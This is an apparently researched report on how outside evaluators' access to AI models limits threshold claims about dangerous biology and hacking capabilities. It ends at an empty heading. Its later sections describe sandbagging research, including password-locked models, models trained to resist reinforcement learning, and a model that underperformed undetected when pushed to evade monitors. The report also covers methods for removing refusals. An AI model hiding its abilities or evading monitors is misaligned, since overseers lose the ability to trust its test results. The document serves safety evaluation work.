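# How model access affects the strength of outside assessments of dangerous AI capabilities

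## Capability thresholds and the kinds of access outside evaluators get

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Some have also set capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework, or a law, requires extra safeguards. Outside evaluators, who can be any person or organization other than the developer, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or an academic group, run their own tests. Their published findings often amount to a threshold claim, a statement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold.

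Suppose two outside evaluators report that two models fall short of the same threshold. One tested its model through the public interface that any customer uses, and the other downloaded its model and ran it on its own machines. All else equal, the second report deserves more belief, because only that evaluator could get past the refusals and filters that may have hidden an ability. But all else is rarely equal. An evaluator with a downloaded copy can usually start only once everybody else has the model too, and knows only as much about its training as the developer has published. An evaluator who works with the developer's cooperation can start earlier and have better information, but still have no way to retrain the model.

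### OpenAI's "High" level for biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not a complete layperson. Assistance is counterfactual only if it enables novices to do more than they could with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can create a threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

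OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and it must also protect the model from theft. For a Critical model in this category, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

No test directly measures what a novice could do with a model's help. OpenAI instead runs several narrower tests and sets an "indicative" score on each. In one, models must find the errors in laboratory procedures that working scientists wrote out from experience. The indicative score is 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 48.44 percent. Deciding from a handful of such scores whether a model is "High" takes judgement, and OpenAI makes that decision internally. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management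 accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI does at least publish how it classifies its models against its capability thresholds. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, it stated that the results for this biology research model met the High threshold and fell below Critical. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, it said it had applied the High safeguards at launch as a precaution, while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The wording of the thresholds may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using the High level at the end of October.

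When a developer publishes a determination, outsiders can check it by running the same tests or different ones. Without a published determination, an outside evaluator's report may be the only public evidence, and any weakness in it goes uncorrected. The evaluator may also have to borrow a threshold from another company's framework. Access matters most in this situation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests on the grounds that trust depends on the public knowing what the tests cover, how developers run them and how the results feed into decisions. If a developer reports none of this, outsiders have to reconstruct it from the model alone.

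### What stands between a tester and a model's ability

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an interface. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on chosen examples.

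Developers have two ways to stop a model from answering dangerous questions that it is able to answer. They can train the model to refuse, and they can add a system-level safeguard, which is a filter or monitor around the model that blocks or alters requests and answers. They usually do both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, noted in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the best performers on one of its tests use both layers to refuse over 90 percent of high-risk biology prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent.

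Refusals that protect ordinary users also interfere with measuring a model's ability. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, but refuses less. Only approved organisations can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of biological risk knowledge. Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and got 63.3 percent right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and got 78.3 percent right. The same weights therefore produced scores 15 points apart. Both scores are below 80 percent, OpenAI's indicative score for High on this test. When OpenAI counted each refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as a correct answer, to allow for ability that the refusals might conceal, its score rose to 85.0 percent. That adjustment is generous, because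 the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, but Astra's 63.3 percent alone would still have given a reader a poor idea of what the weights can do.

A cleaner solution is a helpful-only version of the model, which either was not trained to refuse harmful requests or no longer refuses them. Removing refusals does not by itself add knowledge, and it may change little on questions the model would have answered anyway. On a task that involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, OpenAI reported a score of 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version, compared with an indicative score of 0.60 for the Critical level.

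Helpful-only versions are one tool for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Others are better prompts, software tools such as web search or a code interpreter, more computation per question, and fine-tuning. Poor elicitation makes a negative finding less reliable, because the model may be able to do more than it showed. A positive finding, which indicates that the model reaches the threshold, can still hold because the model showed the ability anyway.

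### From "structured access" to access levels

The debate over how much access outsiders should get began as closed models became the norm. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, observed that developers were restricting access to limit the spread of powerful capabilities, and that this made outside research harder. They suggested giving researchers the minimum access their work needs, through controlled channels, without handing over the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss too much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, treats this black-box access as the necessary minimum and points to its advantages: auditors can query a system repeatedly, and what they observe is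 faithful to how it behaves in practice. These positions are more compatible than they look, because the access evaluators need depends on what they are assessing. Testing the product is the right way to find out what a customer can get from it, but a capability threshold concerns what the model could do for a determined misuser, and the product's behaviour is only part of the evidence for that.

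By 2026 the discussion had moved on to practical arrangements, mostly for closed models. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, excludes open-source models from its scope.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. Casper also co-wrote this paper, so it does not independently confirm the 2024 paper. The scheme separates three things that people tend to group together as "access".

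**Model access** is what the evaluator can do with the model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune on the evaluator's own data. Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, which lets an evaluator estimate performance more precisely from fewer attempts. White-box access is full access, including to the activations (the model's internal state as it processes a text) and the gradients (how changing each weight would change the result). It also allows fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies.

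**Model information** is what the developer tells the evaluator about the model's training data, the set-up in which it will run, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. The set-up matters because the software around a model can change its performance considerably while the weights stay the same. This information can range from full internal reports with transcripts to a bare assurance. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

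The third kind of access is **evaluation time**. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 models had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

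More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities can save an evaluator some time, and good documentation can help them interpret results sooner. But a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data, and an evaluator with only five days can make little use of a long set of internal reports.

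Charnock and colleagues then combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to terms in the EU code. The table lists these levels alongside the two situations in which the developer gives an evaluator no special access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompt the released product, with refusals, live filters and usage limits in place | Whatever is public | After release only |
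| AL1 (black-box) | Prompt pre-release checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch filters off; read the model's reasoning | System prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests, performance of filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune on own data, change how the model picks its words, see log-probabilities and filter responses | Also tool configurations, sampling settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
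| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and alter internal states, fine-tune towards any goal, examine the filters directly | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |
| Open weights | Everything that AL3 allows on the weights themselves; no developer-made helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints or hosted filters | Whatever is public | None before release, no limit afterwards |

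The pre-release checkpoint in the AL1 row is a version of the model saved before launch, and it may differ from the one released to the public.

The label "black-box" can mislead, because AL1 gives evaluators more than a customer has, including helpful-only versions and the power to turn filters off. The step from the public interface to AL1 may therefore matter more for measuring dangerous ability than the step from AL1 to AL2. AL1 and AL2 are also closer than their descriptions suggest. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving evaluators with minimal time, but both levels have the same 20-day minimum and the same information about training data and safeguards. AL2 mainly adds fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues say that they worked from public accounts of what developers provide, and that the EU code can be read in other ways.

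Developers have reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design that competitors want, and a leaked record of how evaluators got past the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts and secure interfaces can address most of these risks, and that AL2 is already within reach. But they wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

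### What a download leaves out

Anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access, the deepest kind of model access, to an open-weight model from the day it is released. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough. Evaluators of closed models have to negotiate for white-box access. This difference is the main reason to expect open release to make outside threshold claims stronger.

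Access to a model's weights does not give an evaluator the other two kinds of access, which are information from the developer and a helpful-only version of the model. An evaluator cannot read from the weights what was in the training data, what the developer's own tests found or which of those tests failed for technical reasons. An evaluator who wants a helpful-only version has to make one or rely on somebody else's, and then has to show that the process did not damage the model's abilities. The weights also come without the filters that run on the developer's servers, but this matters little for a threshold claim, because someone misusing the weights on their own computer would not face those filters either.

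The lack of time before release is more serious, because an evaluator who starts on release day cannot influence the decision to release. If the evaluator then finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, the developer can still tighten its filters or withdraw the service. It can do neither for copies of open weights that are already out, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). However, an evaluator with open weights has no deadline and can return to the same weights years later with better methods.

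A developer could also share its internal reports with outside evaluators, or give them the weights a month before releasing them publicly. OpenAI took a step in this direction with gpt-oss when it took in outside feedback on its own attempt to retrain the model for harm. But OpenAI chose to do this, and an evaluator who can only download the weights has no right to such access.

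## How access limits what a test score can prove

A test score records what a model did under one set of conditions. How much the score understates the model's abilities depends on elicitation, and access determines which elicitation methods an evaluator can use.

### The best score so far

Each elicitation method *m* that an evaluator tries produces a score *s(m)*, and a careful evaluator reports the highest. If *M* is the set of methods that the evaluator's access permits, then

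measured ability = the maximum of *s(m)* over all *m* in *M*.

This is a lower bound, since the model has done this well and a method outside *M* might have brought out more. Wider access replaces *M* with a larger set that still contains all the old methods, so for the same budget the best achievable score can't be lower. An evaluator with full weights could still get a lower score than a colleague who only wrote prompts, for example by spending the week on a failed retraining run, but the evaluator could have used the week to write prompts too.

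Poor access therefore weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. Better access could only have raised a passing score, but when a model fails, evaluators cannot tell whether it lacks the capability or their methods failed to elicit it.

Positive findings can still be wrong for other reasons. The model may have seen the test questions in training or guessed well on multiple choice. If an evaluator picks the best of twenty noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck. More time to rerun tests helps with these problems, but deeper access to the model mostly does not.

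Assessors also have to decide which methods should count. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. They add that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt that nobody has found might still work.

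Their definition deliberately excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. That exclusion is sensible for a closed model that no customer can fine-tune (some developers do sell fine-tuning), but not for an open-weight model, which a misuser can fine-tune. Open release therefore gives evaluators more methods and also raises the standard that a negative finding has to meet.

### What refusals do to a percentage

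In a hypothetical test of 200 tasks, human experts average 45 percent. A model solves 60 tasks and fails 90. On the remaining 50, it refuses or a filter blocks the exchange.

The model solved 60 of the 200 tasks, or 30 percent. It refused 50 tasks and solved 40 percent of the 150 it answered. If it would have failed all the refused tasks, its true success rate is 30 percent. If it would have solved them all, the rate is 55 percent. The expert baseline of 45 percent falls inside that range. To reach it, the model would have to solve 30 of the 50 refused tasks, or 60 percent, which is higher than its rate on the others but still plausible. The evaluator therefore can't determine whether the model meets the baseline.

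The 40 percent figure assumes that refused tasks are about as hard as answered ones. That may be wrong, because developers train models to refuse certain subjects, which may be harder or easier than the rest of the test. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which share the same weights, allow a rough check. When Astra answered a question, it was right about 89 percent of the time. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about 20 percentage points fewer questions and got 15 points more right. This suggests a success rate closer to 75 percent on the questions Astra had refused, which would mean that the 89 percent rate overstates how well the model can do on them.

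Sampling error is much smaller than this. With 200 tasks and a 30 percent success rate, the usual 95 percent margin is about 6 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064.

Because the model refused some tasks, its score could be up to 25 points higher than measured. An evaluator who reported only "30 percent, plus or minus 6" would omit this uncertainty and appear to have comfortably ruled out the expert baseline. Running 800 tasks instead of 200 would halve the sampling error, but if the model still refused a quarter of them, the 25-point uncertainty would remain. Reducing it requires a way around the refusals, such as access to a helpful-only version of the model.

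Even 55 percent is an upper limit only if the 90 failures reflect a lack of ability. Evaluators may record a vague or evasive answer as wrong when it was closer to a refusal. Charnock and colleagues recommend showing evaluators the model's raw reasoning partly because it can help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, contains an extreme case. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused. Human experts score roughly 20 percent. By the arithmetic above, a model that refuses every question could have a true ability anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the score contains no information about ability.

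The researchers also retrained the model to stop refusing, and the retrained version scored above the expert baseline. Refusals don't account for the whole difference, because the same training run included biology material and practice at web browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to compliance and partly to greater skill. Still, reading the 0.0 as a measure of ability would have placed the model far below the experts, when a retrained copy could beat them.

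Of the four main biology tests in that study, only Gryphon drew substantial refusals. The others were mostly harmless stand-ins, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. An evaluator with access only to the public product is most likely to get refusals on the questions closest to the harm, and needs a further argument to connect the model's answers on other questions to the threshold.

### How far a result should move belief

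Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between positive and negative findings. Suppose, for illustration, that before any testing there is a 30 percent probability that a model has reached a threshold. If it has, an evaluator with poor access detects this 50 percent of the time, and one with full access detects it 90 percent of the time. Both evaluators have a false positive rate of 5 percent.

For the evaluator with poor access, the probability that the model is over the threshold and the finding is negative is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability that the model is under the threshold and the finding is negative is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. After a negative finding, the probability that the model is over the threshold is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or about 0.18. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

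| Evaluator's access | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Probability after a negative finding | Probability after a positive finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Full | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Full, with more false alarms | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

A positive finding is persuasive with either level of access, putting the probability that the model has the dangerous ability at 0.81 or 0.89. After a negative finding, that probability is still nearly one in five if the evaluator had poor access, compared with about one in 23 with full access. A developer might reasonably release a model without extra safeguards after a negative finding with full access, but not after one with poor access.

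The last row covers the case where full access also produces more false alarms, for instance because retraining taught the model something it could not do before. This barely weakens the negative finding, but it makes the positive finding weaker than the one made with poor access. Full access therefore gives stronger positive findings only if such errors are kept rare.

At the opposite extreme, a model that refuses everything tests negative whether or not it has the ability, so the probability stays at 0.3, where it was before the test.

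### Models that hide an ability

Evaluators can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when it answers every question and does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to do this to pass a test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. It could also happen by accident, if an attempt to erase dangerous knowledge only hid it, or a model might do it to serve its own goals.

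Evaluators rarely know which abilities their tests have missed in a real model, so researchers build models with a known hidden ability and test which methods recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Recovery on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also recover performance on other kinds. But recovery was worse when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well. This is a limitation for testing dangerous capabilities, because there may be nobody who can demonstrate a skill beyond the level of human experts.

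Later work mostly supports fine-tuning over prompting, with exceptions. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested whether evaluators could detect models that hide abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a team of testers had to identify those two. Without permission to train the models, the testers spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five correctly. They were confident that only a model called Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was hiding an ability. With permission to train and up to 80 more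 person-hours, they recognized that Cedar was hiding an ability but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Detection went poorly, but recovering the ability went much better. A single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the researchers established this for the second model, Oak, only after the contest because the testers had run out of time. Prompting was unreliable, and training the models not to refuse recovered nothing. An evaluator with AL1 access, which includes helpful-only versions but no fine-tuning, could therefore get past refusals and still miss this kind of concealment.

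The same experiments also show that retraining can raise a model's score above its original ability. Oak's hidden ability on a set of hacking challenges was worth about 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35. A model with no hidden ability gained 10 points on a science test. Some of the gain from training was evidently new ability. Including it may not be an error for a model with open weights, since someone seeking to misuse the model could train it the same way. For a closed model that nobody outside can retrain, including it would overstate the danger.

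Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report some of the newest figures in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They told four models to underperform on MMLU and also used password-locked models from the Hofstätter study. The table gives the better result from two prompting methods and the better result from ordinary fine-tuning.

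| Model and how it hides the ability | Best accuracy with prompting | Best accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, under instruction | 30.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, under instruction | 27.8% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, under instruction | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, under instruction | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Mistral-base, password-locked | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| Mistral-instruct, password-locked | 51.4% | 21.5% |

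An evaluator limited to prompts would have badly underestimated Mistral-24B and Llama. Putting five worked examples in the prompt is often a reliable way to improve a score, but it lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3 percent to 15.6 percent. But in the last three rows, prompting gave higher scores than fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results also varied a lot from run to run, and, as Greenblatt and colleagues had found, multiple-choice answers give a model little to learn from. No single method scored highest in every row, which is a good reason to report the highest score from many methods. Niyigaba and colleagues also used the models' internal activations to decide which components to adjust. This raised the locked Mistral-instruct's accuracy to 51.6 percent, far above ordinary fine-tuning but no better than a good prompt.

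Even an evaluator with full training access can miss a dangerous capability by choosing the wrong kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever scored well, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes a good attempt. Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid making good attempts. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity tasks, in a set-up that imitated OpenAI's for gpt-oss, while keeping their performance on related tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless example answers quickly recovered the hidden ability. An evaluator who had tried only reinforcement learning would have wrongly reported that the models lacked it.

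Researchers deliberately built the hidden abilities in all of these experiments. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals, and that their ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. Jang and colleagues found that current leading models can reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training, but are less inclined to act on that reasoning. For the models that evaluators test today, refusals and shallow elicitation are probably more common causes of false negatives than deliberate underperformance. The experiments are more relevant to what negative findings can prove as models improve.

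### From a test score to real help

An evaluator who has every kind of access and uses it well gets a score that reflects the model's full ability on the test. But a written test is still only a proxy for how much the model would help novices in practice, which is what OpenAI's High level concerns.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the connection directly. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI, a baseline similar to OpenAI's, which was the tools available in 2021. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them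 the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759). The researchers had arranged for the models' safety classifiers to be off, so the classifiers do not explain the result.

The results showed some signs of a benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

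These results are much less impressive than the scores of the same generation of models on written biology tests, where leading models had outperformed experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write those test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. The models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have benefited more.

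So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which weakens its negative finding. If the earlier calculation uses 36 percent as the detection rate and keeps the other values unchanged, a probability of 0.3 falls only to 0.22. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models date from mid-2025, well before GPT-6 Astra.

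Model access would not have fixed the small number of finishers, but stable access would have kept the test consistent. The trial lasted eight weeks, twice the EU code's 20 business days, so one like it would be hard to fit in before a release. Eight weeks is also long enough for closed models to change. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and the researchers added them partway through. An open-weight model would have stayed the same throughout.

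## Testing a closed model through its public interface

An evaluator who has no arrangement with the developer can still open an account and send test questions like any other customer. The model is only one part of the system that produces the answers, and several of the other parts can lower a score.

### The path of one test question

Suppose the evaluator sends a virology question to Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, through the programming interface (API) that businesses use.

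The first obstacle is that an evaluator may lose access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block a user over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, after which all of that user's GPT-5 requests fail. After repeated violations, the user's whole organisation can lose access. Several hundred test questions about dangerous pathogens are just the kind of activity these rules target. OpenAI can also respond less visibly. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model may therefore become stricter partway through a test.

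Developers also limit how many requests an account can send in a given time. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may leave evaluators with too few answers for statistically significant results. Declined requests still count towards Anthropic's limit, according to *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for API customers. Anthropic also charges for biology refusals that arrive before the model has written anything.

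Six current Claude models, including Fable 5.1, filter their input with safety classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request. For the Fable models, these cover a large fraction of biology questions with both beneficial and harmful uses, including virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the blocks as intentionally broad. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so in a test that allows web searches, a search result can trigger a block even if the question would not.

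If the virology question gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse it. Earlier conversations may also affect the outcome, because OpenAI improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from other conversations. That complicates the statistics, since evaluators normally treat test questions as independent. Refusals can also lower a score drastically. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while the public version refuses to write even demonstration attacks. A public tester who asked for such attacks could have recorded a score near zero.

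If the model starts to answer, Claude customers can read a summary of its written reasoning, but asking for the reasoning itself can trigger another classifier. A classifier can also stop the answer partway through, and Anthropic tells customers to discard any text already received.

Finally, the answer may come from a model other than the one being tested. In the Claude apps, a biology question blocked on Fable goes to Claude Opus 5 by default, and a blocked hacking question goes to Opus 4.8. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. API customers must turn this switching on. Once they do, requests that follow a switch in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, and only the response's technical fields show this. An evaluator who overlooks those fields would attribute a weaker model's answers to Fable.

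OpenAI used similar rerouting for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* reports that the company sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and recorded the switch in the request logs. It also acknowledges that this could affect legitimate work. The company's safety overview for Astra mentions stricter refusals and broad monitoring, but no rerouting.

### Refusal, filter or inability

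When a question yields no useful answer, the evaluator needs to know why. Anthropic's API returns the status "refusal" both when a classifier blocks a request and when the model itself refuses. A separate category field shows which classifier blocked the request, but it can be empty. OpenAI's API can return the error code "cyber_policy" for requests that OpenAI classifies as potentially suspicious.

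| What the evaluator receives | What it indicates | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Refusal" with a category such as "bio" | A classifier blocked the request | Whether the model could have answered |
| "Refusal" with no category | The model or an unnamed check declined | Which of them declined, and whether the model could have answered |
| A "cyber_policy" error | OpenAI's checks found the request suspicious | Whether the model could have answered |
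| An answer that stops partway through | The model had begun to answer | Whether the rest would have been correct |
| An answer labelled with another model's name | A substitute answered | What the requested model could have done |
| A complete answer that is vague or wrong | No safeguard reported a block | Whether the model lacked the ability, avoided the subject or held back |

Evaluation software can record some of these signals automatically. For example, software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) labels a final refusal from Claude "content_filter". This lets evaluators separate blocked questions from wrong answers, if their scoring takes the label into account.

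A vague or wrong answer is the hardest case because it comes with no code. The model's full reasoning would help, but it has become less reliable evidence. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

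Evaluators can also test the same skill on harmless material. If a model is excellent at finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures but gives vague answers about a dangerous pathogen, the vagueness is probably not due to a general lack of laboratory skill. If it does badly on both, it is more likely to lack the skill. The harmless task has to be different enough from the sensitive subject to avoid the filters, but the more it differs, the less it shows about the dangerous task. Avoiding the filters is difficult in biology because Anthropic's classifiers also block some beneficial research.

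### Which model is answering?

Many customers use models through resellers, who can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect this from outside. They looked especially at quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely.

Most methods that relied on text alone failed to distinguish a model from its quantized version. Classifiers trained on models' writing had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy in earlier work, but they did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used them for this task. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could make it give a false name. Quantization barely changed benchmark scores, with one large Llama model scoring 78.17 percent on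 the MMLU exam before it and 77.84 percent after. A statistical comparison of the texts could detect some quantized large models, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version.

Log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but the customer needs a copy of the model for comparison, and only the developer has a copy of a closed model. Cai and colleagues saw more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model it is running. In their test with a small model, the hardware reduced output by less than 3 percent under heavy load, but providers would have to adopt it.

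A newer method does much better when a reseller replaces the model entirely. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, and these differ from one model to another. The tester collects 50 answers to each of five prompts and compares them with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API. For each prompt *j*, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, *pⱼ*, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sources behave identically. The method combines the five values as follows:

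*T* = the average of tan[π(½ − *pⱼ*)]

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

Suppose four prompts show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5, and a fifth gives 0.001. The first four contribute zero to the average and the fifth contributes about 318, so *T* is about 64. The combined p-value is then about 0.005, well below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so one revealing prompt is enough to detect a substitute.

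Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models. For the four they studied at different sample sizes, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, it was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time with 250 requests, and each test cost less than five US cents. But changes to a model's settings cause false alarms. When the researchers made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, the test rejected it every time, although the model was the same.

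This test usually treats the developer's own API as the trusted source, so it can catch a dishonest reseller but cannot show whether the developer is serving the model it describes. It would probably also miss rerouting that affects only dangerous requests, because a request to pick a colour is unlikely to trigger a biology classifier.

A tester can monitor a developer's own interface for changes by comparing its present behaviour with its past behaviour. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first words. Even a tiny change to the model can shift that split, so the tester repeats the prompts later and checks whether the answers still vary in the same way. They tried this on 131 endpoints (individual access points to models) and found that most had usable prompts.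 Monitoring can be more sensitive when an interface returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

A closed model's behavior can change without anyone noticing. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who detects a change knows that earlier results may no longer apply, but not what changed or whether the model became more dangerous. Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders cannot test it again. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that most of the developers reviewed gave too little information about model versions, including their filters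 and other added components, for others to reproduce research.

### Fine-tuning as a paid service

Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models for a fee. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. But the developer still controls what customers can train and what the resulting model can output. OpenAI, for example, runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

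Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access only if it is unfiltered. A developer that screens training data for dangerous content will reject the examples most useful for estimating what a determined misuser could achieve. Harmless examples can still help, as they did in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. But an evaluator who got a low score after training the model only on permitted examples would not know what capabilities unrestricted training could have revealed.

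### What a public test can prove

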